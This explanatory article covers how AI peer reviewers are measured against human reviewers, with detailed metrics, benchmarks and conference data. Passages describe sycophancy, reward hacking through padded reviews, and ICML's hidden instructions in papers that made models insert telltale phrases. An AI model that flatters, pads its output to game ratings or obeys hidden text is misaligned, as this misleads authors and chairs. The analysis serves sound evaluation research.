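# AI Reviewers and Human Judgement: Measuring Agreement with Peer Reviewers, and the Risks of Optimising for It

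## What does it mean for a model to share reviewers' preferences?

In peer review, researchers judge one another's work before a conference or journal publishes it. An AI reviewer is a language model, alone or with tools such as a literature search, that reads a paper and writes a review or gives the paper a score. A language model is a computer program that has learned from a large body of text to predict what text comes next, and can therefore write answers, summaries and criticism on request. Such models began to produce credible reviews of whole manuscripts around 2023, according to *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

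Developers commonly test an AI reviewer by measuring how closely its scores, rankings or criticisms agree with those of human reviewers. In *Beyond Imitation*, Clanuwat (2026) objects that such tests have mostly measured imitation and have neglected what peer review is for, above all detecting errors. How far this objection applies depends on what the human reviewers produce.

### The review process

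In computer science, conferences publish full papers, and the leading ones carry as much prestige as journals. Two of the largest in machine learning are the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). ICML 2026 received 24,661 papers. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) count 17,886 reviewers, many of whom had to review because they had submitted papers themselves.

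Each paper goes to several reviewers, usually four at ICML. The ICML form asks reviewers to summarise the paper, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and list questions for the authors. They also score soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4, give an overall recommendation from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), and rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. The authors then reply. According to ICLR's guide for reviewers, authors may then revise the paper, reviewers discuss it and may change their scores, and the area chair can call a meeting about a borderline case. The area chair, a researcher who oversees the reviewing of a batch of papers, recommends a decision on each, and more senior chairs make the final decision.

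Accepted papers fall into tiers. Most become posters, which the authors present beside a printed sheet, and a few earn a spotlight or an oral presentation. ICLR (2026) accepted 5,355 papers, or 27.4% of its valid submissions. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Statistics* reports an average reviewer score of 3.96 for rejected papers, 5.35 for posters and 6.39 for orals. The ranges overlap a good deal, though. At least one rejected paper averaged 7.00, and at least one accepted paper averaged 2.50. Area chairs weigh the scores rather than simply adding them up.

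The "human reviewer" in this literature is mostly a machine-learning researcher, because machine-learning conferences publish reviews that most journals would keep confidential. ICLR runs its reviewing on OpenReview, a website where anyone can read the submissions, reviews and discussion or download them in bulk. It publishes reviews of rejected papers too, whereas ICML releases them only for accepted papers. This openness has supplied researchers with data. Wu and colleagues list one system trained on 79,000 expert reviews and another trained on 99,000 reviews of 27,000 papers, and few of the collections they list cover several disciplines. The reviewers are also often junior. PhD students were the largest group, at 37%, among those who answered a survey after ICML 2026.

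Midway through the ICLR 2026 discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview and released the names of authors and reviewers. Reports of threats and collusion followed. The organisers assigned new area chairs and reset every score to its value before the authors had replied. Using these scores as the human standard therefore means comparing a model with reviewers' initial judgements.

### Four meanings of preference

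Researchers use "human preference" for at least four things, and a model can match people on one of them while missing the others.

The simplest preference to compare is the score a paper gets. If reviewers give a paper a 4 and the model gives it a 7, the model is off by three points. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes an experiment in which six OpenAI models, all since superseded, reviewed 137 papers from a 2017 conference on computational linguistics. Four of the models accepted nearly every paper and the other two accepted about two-thirds, whereas the conference had accepted fewer than a quarter.

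A model that scores papers too high may still rank them in the same order as reviewers. If reviewers give three papers 3, 5 and 6, and a model gives them 7, 8 and 9, its scores are much too high but its order is perfect. Conversely, a model that gives every paper the conference average will be close to the reviewers' scores on a typical paper, but it cannot rank the papers.

A model could also share reviewers' views of a paper's faults. This is different from agreeing on the score, because two reviewers may both recommend rejection, one because a proof fails and the other because the experiments are too small. Some criticisms also do not affect the score. ICLR's guide includes an example of a good negative review, which gives four numbered reasons for rejection and ends with a list of improvements that, the reviewer notes, "did not impact the score". A model that reproduced only that list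 would match many of the reviewer's comments but none of the reasons for rejection.

Finally, people can judge the reviews themselves, rather than the paper, and prefer one review to another. Area chairs at ICML 2026 rated reviews from 0 to 6 for how helpful and insightful they were, and AAAI-26 surveyed its participants about the AI reviews it had supplied alongside the human ones. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts and found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct. Such a result is compatible with low agreement in the other senses, because readers may like a review for raising points that no human reviewer raised.

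### Preference and correctness

Correctness is separate from all of these. A criticism is correct if the paper has the fault described, whether or not anyone else makes the same criticism.

In an invented case, a paper presents software that predicts which patients will return to hospital. Three of its four reviewers write that the same patients appear in both the training data and the test data, which would make the results worthless. They are wrong, because the authors separated the patients beforehand and explain this in an appendix that the reviewers did not read (ICML, for one, does not require reviewers to read appendices). Two AI reviewers then read the paper. One repeats the complaint and gives a low score. It matches the human reviewers on the score, the paper's rank and the fault, and the area chair may well like its review best because it confirms what the others wrote. The other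 finds the appendix, reports that the separation is sound, and points out an equation error that nobody else noticed. In a test of agreement, its review would count as missing one criticism and making one spurious one.

Clanuwat inserts logical contradictions into conference papers and checks whether AI reviewers find them. The tester then knows where the fault is without asking a reviewer.

That method suits only part of a reviewer's work. Whether patients appear twice in a dataset is a question of fact, but informed people disagree about whether a result is important, and there is no answer key. The ICML form tells reviewers to assess soundness separately from impact, since a paper can be rigorous but modest. It is reasonable to ask a model to match expert opinion on significance, because that opinion is close to what we want to know. When the question is soundness, expert opinion is only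 evidence of whether the paper is sound, and it can mislead.

### How models learn what reviewers like

Supervised fine-tuning is one of the two main ways a developer can bring a model closer to human reviewers. The developer trains the model further on papers paired with the reviews people wrote about them, so that its own text comes to resemble those reviews. The model picks up their format and tone, along with the reviewers' habits. If the reviewers often complained about missing experiments, so will the model.

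In reinforcement learning, the model writes a review, some procedure gives it a numerical score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. The reward may come from people, a formula, or a judge model, which is a language model that grades or compares reviews in place of a person. Wu and colleagues describe a system called Remor whose reward combines several qualities, including criticism, relevance and practical suggestions, to bring its reviews closer to what people prefer. General-purpose chatbots have also been through preference training before anyone asks them to review a paper. Verma explains that human annotators compare several responses to the same request and mark the ones they prefer, and developers then tune the model towards those choices.

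One suspected by-product is sycophancy, the tendency to shift a judgement, without new evidence, towards what the listener seems to want. A sycophantic reviewer would give papers undeserved praise.

The more general problem is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. Review length is an example. Reviewers who took trouble over a paper used to write more, so length was a fair sign of care. At ICML 2026, an extra 1,000 characters was associated with a rise of 0.20 in the area chairs' quality rating, on a standardised scale from −2.5 to 2.5. If a developer now trains a model to earn high ratings, careful analysis would raise them, but padding might too, and padding is much easier to produce. The link between length and care held only while nobody was exploiting it. Reinforcement learning researchers call this failure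 reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing better at what it was meant to measure.

### AI-written reviews at ICLR and ICML

Models already write a good share of the reviews at these conferences. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, used detection software to classify 15,899 of the ICLR 2026 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated, and found some AI involvement in more than half. The 21% is best read as an estimate, because detectors make mistakes. Emi's company, Pangram, sells the software, but it sensibly tested the detector on reviews from 2022, before chatbots were in wide use, and the detector marked none as fully AI-generated. That test doesn't cover reviews that a person wrote and a model then polished. Saha and colleagues, cited by Kim and colleagues, tried five detectors on about 50,000 reviews and found that they often mistook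 polished human reviews for AI-written ones. The ICLR organisers ran two detectors of their own, called the accuracy of such systems "far from perfect", and left area chairs to judge the reviews that both had flagged.

Emi also found that reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores, and suggests sycophancy as a cause. Another possible explanation is that hurried or lenient reviewers are the most inclined to hand the work to a model. The comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

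ICML 2026 dealt with that kind of problem by running a randomised trial of two policies on language models in reviewing. The conservative policy banned any use of them. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to evaluate the paper or draft the review. Among the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy, the organisers moved a random tenth to the conservative policy. In a second comparison, they randomly assigned about 1,900 willing reviewers to one of the two policies and looked at 940 papers that had reviews from both groups.

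Kim and colleagues found that the choice of policy had almost no effect on decisions. The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers moved to the ban and 26.5% of those left under the permissive policy. Their mean scores were 3.31 and 3.32 respectively. Within the 940 shared papers, the average score differed by 0.002. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 5.5% to 7% longer. Area chairs rated them very slightly higher in the comparison of papers, and no higher in the comparison of reviewers.

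Many ICML reviewers broke the rules on using language models. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of those under the ban said they had used one, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported at least one use that it expressly forbade. The true rates may be higher, because the survey left out reviewers whom ICML had already caught. ICML had caught them by hiding instructions in the submitted files that would make a model insert two telltale phrases into its review. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report that the conference rejected 497 papers because 398 reviewers had broken the rules.

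The trial therefore measured the effect of a rule about using models, and only loosely the effect of using one. The assignment did change behaviour. Pangram's software classified 48% of sampled reviews from reviewers randomly assigned to the ban as human-written, against 35% from the permissive group. But both groups' reviews included AI text, and neither policy allowed a model to judge a paper. We cannot infer from equal acceptance rates whether a model's judgement is as good as a reviewer's, or whether either group's criticisms were correct.

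AI-written reviews in a dataset make it harder to measure a model's agreement with human reviewers. If models wrote a fifth of the reviews, a new model that matches them is partly matching other models. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found that AI reviewers' scores track one another more closely than they track human scores, so AI-written reviews left in the human pool could inflate the next model's measured agreement with humans. Baumann and colleagues used Emi's labels to separate human reviews from AI-written ones. For 2027, ICLR wants reviewers to write a first, unpolished version without AI tools, and will treat a substantial mismatch between that version and the final review as misrepresentation.

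## How is a model's agreement with reviewers measured?

Which of two AI reviewers agrees better with human reviewers can depend on the measure. Suppose ten papers have human scores of 4, 4, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8. Reviewer A gives every paper a 6, so it matches the human score on six papers but is useless for choosing between them. Reviewer B scores every paper one point too harshly, so it never matches the exact score but puts the papers in the right order.

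### Distance between scores

The simplest measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's score and the human one:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|A_i - \bar{H}_i\right|$$

Mean absolute error is $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|A_i - \bar{H}_i|$, where $A_i$ is the model's score for paper $i$, $\bar{H}_i$ is the average of that paper's human scores, and $N$ is the number of papers. If one model is two points off on four papers and exact on six, its error is 0.8. A second model that is one point off on all ten has an error of 1.0, so the first model does better on this measure. Squaring the errors before averaging them reverses the ranking (1.6 for the first model, 1.0 for the second), because a two-point miss then counts four times as much as a one-point miss.

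Human scores cluster, so a model that gave every paper the same score could still have a low error. In the test set used in *Beyond Rating* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), 70% of the human scores were a 5 or a 6 on a scale that runs to 10. Li, Ma and colleagues warn that a model can fit such a distribution without reviewing well. Qwen3-8B, a small model, had a lower error than GPT-5.2 (1.03 against 1.14), although they found Qwen3-8B's reviews much thinner.

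Averaging the errors without dropping their signs gives the bias, which shows whether a model is harsh or generous. It is 0 for A and −1 for B. B's fault is easy to cure, since adding a point to every score removes the error entirely. Nothing of the sort helps A. Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, apply a slightly more general correction to four models:

$$A' = aA + b, \qquad a = \frac{\sigma_H}{\sigma_A}, \qquad b = \mu_H - a\mu_A$$

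Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the human scores $H$ and the model's scores $A$. The corrected scores have the same average and standard deviation as the human scores, and the papers stay in the same order. The correction does not remove differences between fields. All four models still scored papers on learning theory too low, by 0.36 to 0.62 points, while papers on AI ethics and society came out too high.

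An average of four reviewers' scores is steadier than any one reviewer's score, so a model's distance from the average is not comparable with the distance between two reviewers. Qin and colleagues therefore also compute the model's average distance from each individual reviewer. With a basic prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 was 1.58 points from the reviewers' average but 1.83 from a single reviewer. The human baseline, which is the same measure applied to two reviewers of the same paper, was 1.40. Even this comparison favours a model that gives middling scores. If two reviewers give a paper 4 and 8, a model that gives it 6 is two points from each of them, while they are four points from each other.

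### Order

Correlation captures whether the model's scores rise and fall with the human ones. It runs from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1. Pearson's version is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (A_i - \mu_A)(\bar{H}_i - \mu_H)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (A_i - \mu_A)^2 \; \sum_i (\bar{H}_i - \mu_H)^2}}$$

Spearman's version applies the same formula to the papers' ranks instead of their scores, so only the order counts. Reviewer B gets 1 on both versions. The formula is undefined for Reviewer A, because A's scores never vary, which makes the denominator zero.

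Error and correlation can diverge in real data as easily as in the invented case. Qin and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.2 ten different prompts for the same 7,083 submissions to ICLR 2024. With the basic prompt, its scores were 1.46 points too high on average. Adding an area chair's instructions to be selective and to choose the lower rating when undecided cut the bias to 0.20 and the mean absolute error from 1.58 to 0.94, but the Spearman correlation rose only from 0.377 to 0.387. The model gave lower scores but was hardly any better at telling strong papers from weak ones. Another prompt, with explicit instructions to form a rating and then usually subtract about a point, cut the bias to 0.05 but produced the lowest correlation of the ten, 0.321.

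In the same study, the researchers trained SciBERT, a much older and smaller language model, to predict the human scores directly from the papers' text, for use in a statistical adjustment. On papers it had not trained on, its error was 0.79 and its correlation 0.61. DeepSeek-V3.2 did not match either figure with any prompt. SciBERT does not write reviews, so a model can evidently agree well with human scores without being able to say what is wrong with a paper.

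Some researchers distrust correlation. *DeepInstructor* (2026) compares 112,001 pairs of human reviewers and finds a Spearman correlation of only 0.18, although 80% of the pairs are within two points of each other. It concludes that Spearman correlation fails as a measure of consistency and that closeness is the better test. But "within two points" is a very lax standard when most scores are near the middle of the scale. Reviewer A, who did not distinguish between any of the papers, meets it ten times out of ten. Both figures are useful, because reviewers usually give similar scores, but within that narrow range one reviewer's score is a poor guide to another's.

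Pairwise ranking accuracy is easier to interpret. It is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the paper that people preferred:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{pairs the model orders as people did}}{\text{pairs to which people gave unequal scores}}$$

Ten papers make 45 pairs. People tied 17 of these pairs (15 among the six middling papers, one between the top two and one between the bottom two), which leaves 28. Reviewer B orders all 28 correctly, while Reviewer A orders none because it never ranks one paper above another.

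It is also possible to skip the scores, show the model two papers at a time and ask which is better. The difficulty is the number of pairs, since 1,000 papers make 499,500 of them. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) gets by with 20,000 random comparisons of 1,000 ICLR 2025 submissions, at a cost of about 120 dollars. It then fits a Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each paper a strength $\theta$ such that

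$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

and chooses the strengths that make the observed results most likely. Sorting the papers by strength gives a full ranking. *APRES* (2026) does the same job with Glicko-2, a rating system best known from chess, and gives the model a review of each paper to read alongside it.

### Acceptance and tiers

Researchers can also compare a model's verdicts with a conference's decisions. Plain accuracy is a poor measure of this agreement, because a model that rejected every paper submitted to ICLR 2026 would have matched the decision 73% of the time.

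The area under the curve, or AUC, avoids this. Imagine accepting every paper above some threshold of the model's score. Lowering the threshold lets in more of the papers that the conference really accepted, and more of those it rejected. The curve plots the first share against the second as the threshold falls. The area beneath it equals the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper outscores a randomly chosen rejected one, with a tie counting as half:

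$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{acc}}\, n_{\text{rej}}}\sum_{a}\sum_{r}\left(\mathbf{1}[A_a > A_r] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[A_a = A_r]\right)$$

The sums run over the accepted papers $a$ and the rejected papers $r$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. If the conference accepts only the two papers with an 8, there are 16 pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper. B scores the accepted paper higher in every pair, so its AUC is 1. A gives both papers the same score in every pair, so its AUC is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

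| Measure | Reviewer A (always 6) | Reviewer B (always a point low) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Mean squared error | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Bias | 0 | −1 |
| Scores within two points | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Correlation | undefined | 1 |
| Unequal pairs in the right order | 0 of 28 | 28 of 28 |
| AUC, if the top two papers get in | 0.5 | 1 |

Because AUC depends only on order, it takes no account of a model's leniency.

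Acceptance tiers allow a finer test than accept-or-reject decisions. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) finds that scores from three models separate rejected papers from accepted ones but not posters from orals. *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking* (2026) reports that a system built around comparing papers does better. On papers from ICML 2025, its scores rose from 30.7 for rejected papers to 50.2 for posters and 65.2 for spotlights and orals. Both papers rely on significance tests, which show that a difference between groups is unlikely to be due to chance. AUC would measure how often a model scores a paper from a lower tier above one from a higher tier, which significance tests don't.

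Human ratings, by contrast, easily separated posters from orals in the first of these comparisons. This was almost inevitable, because area chairs see the ratings when they recommend which papers become orals. A tier is partly a summary of the reviewers' scores, so a model that predicts tiers is predicting what a committee did with those scores. *Allocate Marginal Reviews*, which sorts papers by tier and then by average score to produce its human ordering, acknowledges that this ordering reflects the conference's process rather than the papers' true quality.

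### MMReview and its preference task

Gao, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *MMReview*, gathered many of these measures into one benchmark. They collected 51,881 papers with public reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS (another large machine-learning conference) and the journal *Nature Communications*, and cut them down to 240 papers in 17 fields, from computer vision to economics. For one of their filters, a model summarised each paper twice, once from the abstract and once from the full text. They kept the papers whose two summaries differed most, taking this as a sign that the full text had more to offer, although a paper with a misleading abstract would also pass the filter.

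The benchmark has 13 tasks. Five follow the steps of writing a review: summarise the paper, list its strengths, list its weaknesses, score its soundness and score its presentation. Four ask for an outcome, such as an overall score or a decision to accept or reject the paper after reading the human reviews. One asks the model to compare papers. The other three test whether false or hidden text can mislead the model, and two of these use strengths and weaknesses that the researchers had reversed. The advertised total of 6,724 questions comes from giving the models about 2,300 questions in three forms: plain text, text with figures, and images of the pages.

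Soundness and presentation have only 32 questions each, on a scale from 1 to 4. Six models from four developers recorded exactly the same errors, 0.47 for soundness and 0.44 for presentation. ChatGPT-4o, a much stronger model, did worse, with errors of 0.84 and 0.94. Gao and colleagues call it surprising that smaller models did better on these tasks. The most likely explanation is that the six models gave every paper the same score, probably a 3, which happened to be close to the reviewers' scores.

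The preference task avoids that problem by forcing a choice. The model is given two papers from different tiers (oral, spotlight, poster or reject) and must choose the better one based on quality, clarity, significance, originality, soundness and presentation. It answers only "1" or "2". Models often favour whichever paper comes first, so the researchers repeat each comparison with the order reversed. The answer counts as correct if it picks the higher-tier paper. Journals have no orals or posters, so the pairs must come from the conferences, and the task covers a much narrower range of sciences than the full benchmark.

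It is also small. With 96 questions and an accuracy of $p$, the standard error, which is the typical size of the luck in the result, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{96}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.74 \times 0.26}{96}} \approx 0.045$$

or 4.5 percentage points. If the 96 questions include both orders of each pair, there are only 48 separate comparisons and the error could be as large as 6.3 points. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it, and a very small count by current standards), scored 73.96%. Claude Sonnet 4, then one of Anthropic's leading models, scored 72.92%. That is 71 right answers against 70. When the same papers came with their figures, the small model fell to 57% and Claude to 70%, which suggests that the first result was luck or a fault in the recording. These models are long out of date in any case, and the scores are of historical interest only.

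A single accuracy figure also mixes easy and hard questions. Telling an oral from a reject is easier than telling a spotlight from a poster, so a benchmark could raise every model's score by including more comparisons between papers with widely different decisions.

### Citations instead of reviewers

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats citations as the research community's verdict, in place of reviewers' judgements. Its benchmark, SciJudgeBench, tests whether a model can tell which of two papers has collected significantly more citations. The team built 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers. The papers in each pair must come from the same field and period, because old papers in busy fields would otherwise have an advantage.

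The model sees each pair of papers twice, with the order swapped, and a pair counts as correct only if the model chooses the right paper both times. Random guessing would score 25% on average, and always picking the first paper would score zero. If each order were marked separately, both strategies would score about 50%, so the position bias would be hidden. The smallest untrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, scored 5.3% under the stricter rule, so it was probably choosing by position most of the time (or failing to give a usable answer). GPT-5.4 scored 81.6%.

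Citation preferences overlap with reviewers' preferences. After training on citation pairs alone, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters improved from 76.8% to 88.5% at picking which of two ICLR papers had the higher review scores. It also improved from 78.1% to 86.3% at picking which of two papers had attracted more attention online. Citations, review scores and online attention may all reflect a paper's importance, or they may all reflect fashion. To test whether the model was simply recognising famous authors or institutions, Tong and colleagues paired papers linked to the same academic, and the gains persisted. The effect of fashionable topics is harder to rule out, though they also found gains on pairs with closely similar subjects.

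The model can't assess soundness, because it is given only titles, abstracts and publication dates, and nobody can check a proof from an abstract. Citations are a reasonable standard for significance, and they draw on far more readers than a panel of four. But they are slow, as Tong and colleagues acknowledge, because some important papers go unrecognised for years. People also cite papers for many reasons, including to dispute them.

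### Matching the text

None of these measures touches what a review says. The older way of comparing texts is to count shared words. ROUGE-L, for example, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, not necessarily side by side. If that sequence has $L$ words and the texts have $m$ and $n$, the usual score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

Suppose a human reviewer writes "The proof of Theorem 2 is wrong." A model that writes "The proof of Theorem 2 is correct" shares six words out of seven and scores 0.86. A model that writes "Lemma 4 fails, which invalidates the second theorem" may have found the same fault, but scores 0.27. BERTScore, a later measure, compares numerical representations of the words' meanings, so synonyms count. Wu and colleagues say such measures are fast and repeatable, but object that they capture overlap rather than scientific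 validity and can give a sound criticism a low score because of its phrasing. Li and colleagues found that ROUGE-L did not track which models' ratings were closest to the human ones.

The newer approach is to break each review into review items, meaning single criticisms aimed at one aspect of the paper, and have a judge model decide which items match. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026), a study of 20 submissions in computer architecture, sets out the standard quantities:

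$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{human comments that the AI matched}}{\text{all human comments}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{AI comments that match a human one}}{\text{all AI comments}}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose human reviewers raise five weaknesses and the model raises twelve, and five of the model's comments match four of the human ones. Recall is then 0.80, precision is 0.42 and $F_1$ is 0.55. Severity-weighted recall weights each human comment by its seriousness, so missing a fatal flaw lowers the score more than missing a typo. Recall alone is easy to inflate, because a model that lists every complaint it can think of will eventually match the human ones. Precision falls when a model does this, but it also treats a correct comment that no human made as a false alarm, as in the hospital example.

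### Beyond Rating and valid disagreement

Li and colleagues build on item matching because they think a review is useful for its arguments rather than its score. They started from more than 16,000 ICLR and NeurIPS papers and tested models on 1,000 of them. They used a judge model, Qwen3-235B, to split each review into individual points and determine whether an AI point and a human point match.

Their main innovation deals with reviewers who raise different things. Ordinary recall over the whole panel expects the model to reproduce everyone's complaints at once, which no human reviewer does. Max-Recall instead compares the model with each reviewer separately and keeps the best result:

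$$\text{Max-Recall} = \max_k \; \frac{\text{points of reviewer } k \text{ that the AI matched}}{\text{all points of reviewer } k}$$

Suppose one reviewer raises four weaknesses and the model matches one of them, while another raises two and the model matches both. Recall over the panel is three out of six, or 0.5. Max-Recall is 1, because the model has fully covered one expert's view. Max-Recall is fairer, but it also makes high scores easier to get for reasons unrelated to the model. The model can get a perfect score by matching a reviewer who raises only one obvious weakness, and every extra reviewer adds another chance of a good match.

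A model may side with one reviewer against the others, but if it correctly raises a point that all of them missed, it gets no credit and its precision falls. Li and colleagues also removed papers whose reviewers' scores varied widely, along with reviews by less confident reviewers. These exclusions make the data cleaner but leave out papers of the kind on which valid disagreement is most common.

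Two further measures fill out the picture. One sorts every point into eight categories, such as novelty, soundness and experiments, and compares the mix in AI and human reviews using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_{KL} = \sum_x D_H(x)\,\log\frac{D_H(x)}{D_{AI}(x)}$$

$D_H(x)$ and $D_{AI}(x)$ are the shares of human and AI points in category $x$, and the result is zero when the two mixes are identical. The comparison is over the whole test set, so a model could match the human mix perfectly while criticising the novelty of the wrong papers. The other measure checks the questions that a review asks the authors, and it needs no human review. It comes closest in the benchmark to testing correctness. The judge checks that the paper contains whatever a question asks the authors to explain, and that anything extra a question asks for is missing from the paper.

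To test whether these text measures are any good, Li and colleagues compare them with the models' rating errors. Models that recalled more of the human-named weaknesses also gave scores closer to the human ones, with a correlation of −0.78 between recall and error. This is an awkward argument for a paper that starts from the premise that ratings are a poor guide to a review's worth. The evidence is also thin. It appears to rest on nine models, two of which, both from the Llama family, had by far the lowest recall and the largest errors. Recalculating from the published figures without those two gives a correlation of about −0.27, which is hardly distinguishable from zero with only seven models.

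### Should a good review also behave like a human one?

In *PRAIB*, Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026) argue that a high-quality review should mirror the way people engage with a paper, as well as match their criticisms. A model could satisfy a checklist of good qualities with a long, intricate review that covers no more than a compact human one, and a benchmark that measured only those qualities would not detect the padding.

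They compared 11,000 AI reviews of 1,000 ICLR and NeurIPS papers with the human reviews. They measured length, variety of vocabulary, reading difficulty, references to particular figures or equations, citations that really exist, and whether the review engages with the mathematics. In their main table they highlight the model whose value is closest to the human one. They also measure agreement on ratings with Krippendorff's alpha:

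$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between ratings of the same paper, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same ratings were shuffled randomly among papers. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Unlike correlation, alpha can be calculated when papers have different numbers of reviewers. To test a model, Żurawicki and colleagues add it to the human panel and see whether alpha rises or falls. With four human reviewers, though, six of the ten pairs on the enlarged panel don't include the model, so the result largely measures how well the humans agree with one another.

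Their recall figures are hard to compare with those from other benchmarks. By their count, GPT-5 covered 93% of human-named weaknesses, while GPT-5.2 covered only 42% in *Beyond Rating*, even though Max-Recall uses the score for whichever reviewer the model matches best. The models and papers differ, but probably not by enough to explain such a gap. The two teams also used different judge models and different instructions for splitting and matching points, and a lenient judge will count more matches. GPT-5 listed about ten weaknesses per paper, against fewer than six in a human review, and the recall figures were published without a measure of precision.

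Clanuwat's objection about imitation applies to the wider argument. Human reviewers engaged with the mathematics in 43% of reviews and GPT-5 in 76%. OpenReviewer, a small model trained on human reviews, did so in 40%, which makes it the best model if models are judged by closeness to the human figure. But reviewers skip equations because they are busy or lack the expertise to follow them, and it would be perverse to prefer a model for skipping them too. Żurawicki and colleagues partly concede this when they suggest elsewhere that GPT-5's attention to the mathematics could complement human reviewing.

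Their case is stronger for length and readability. GPT-5's reviews were 2.7 times as long as human ones and much harder to read, and their readers are short of time. The human figure is a sensible reference point here because it reflects what readers can cope with, but it is changing. Between 2018 and 2025, the average ICLR review's score on a standard readability scale fell from 43.6 to 34.3, with most of the drop after the release of ChatGPT. Żurawicki and colleagues think AI-written text is the main cause.

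## How closely do models match reviewers who disagree with each other?

In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) add in *Review Arcade* that in 2021 the second committee accepted roughly 15% of the papers that the first rejected. The two figures are consistent if each committee accepts about 23 of every 100 papers. Both committees would then accept the same 11 or 12 papers, compared with about five if they chose at random.

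Individual reviewers disagree even more. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.14 between human scores for the same paper in a small sample from ICLR, and 0.18 across all the ICLR reviews. Hatzel and colleagues found 0.26 at ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system of the main computational linguistics conferences. The highest figure, 0.55, comes from *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) by Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the programme chairs of NeurIPS in 2014. They calculated it after using a statistical model to estimate and remove differences in how harsh or generous each reviewer was. Some of the disagreement in the raw figures therefore comes from reviewers using the scale differently. The rest of the gap may have other causes, such as the 2014 conference being much smaller than today's.

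Cortes and Lawrence also followed the papers for seven years. Reviewers' quality scores correlated with later citations among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, but not among accepted papers. They concluded that the 2014 process was good at spotting poor papers but bad at spotting good ones. Hatzel and colleagues see the same pattern in their data, where reviewers correlated at 0.41 on rejected papers and 0.21 on accepted ones, but the first figure is based on 26 papers and could easily be off by 0.17. Selecting papers for acceptance also narrows their range of scores, which lowers any correlation among them.

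### What the noise allows

Suppose that reviewer $j$'s score for paper $i$ is the sum of two parts:

$$H_{ij} = T_i + e_{ij}$$

$T_i$ is the shared view, meaning the average score that an endless supply of reviewers would give the paper. $e_{ij}$ is this reviewer's personal departure from it, which has nothing to do with anyone else's. The correlation between two reviewers is then the shared view's portion of the total variance (the variance is the standard deviation squared):

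$$\rho = \frac{\text{var}(T)}{\text{var}(T) + \text{var}(e)}$$

With $\rho = 0.18$, the shared view accounts for 18% of the variation in scores and the reviewers' personal departures for 82%. Now imagine a perfect model that knows the shared view exactly. Its correlation with a single reviewer is

$$\sqrt{\rho} = \sqrt{0.18} \approx 0.42$$

It does better against an average of $k$ reviewers, because their personal departures partly cancel out. With four reviewers,

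$$\sqrt{\frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.72}{1.54}} \approx 0.68$$

Another human reviewer correlates with that average at only $0.42 \times 0.68 \approx 0.29$, because the newcomer has a personal departure too.

| Two reviewers | Perfect model and one reviewer | Perfect model and mean of four | Another human and mean of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
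| 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.68 |

So a correlation of 0.4 with one reviewer, which looks poor, may be close to the best that anything could achieve. The human baseline is also very easy to beat. A model overtakes the extra human in the second row once its correlation with the shared view passes 0.42, and it can do that just by being less noisy than a reviewer, with no more knowledge. It may not even need to understand the paper. If polished writing happened to correlate at 0.5 with the shared view, a model that scored only polish would reach 0.34 and beat the human. SciBERT, the small score predictor that Qin and colleagues trained, reached 0.61.

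The shared view is only the average opinion, and it includes any mistake that most reviewers would make. A reviewer who departs from it is not always wrong, because a theorist and an engineer can reasonably value the same paper differently.

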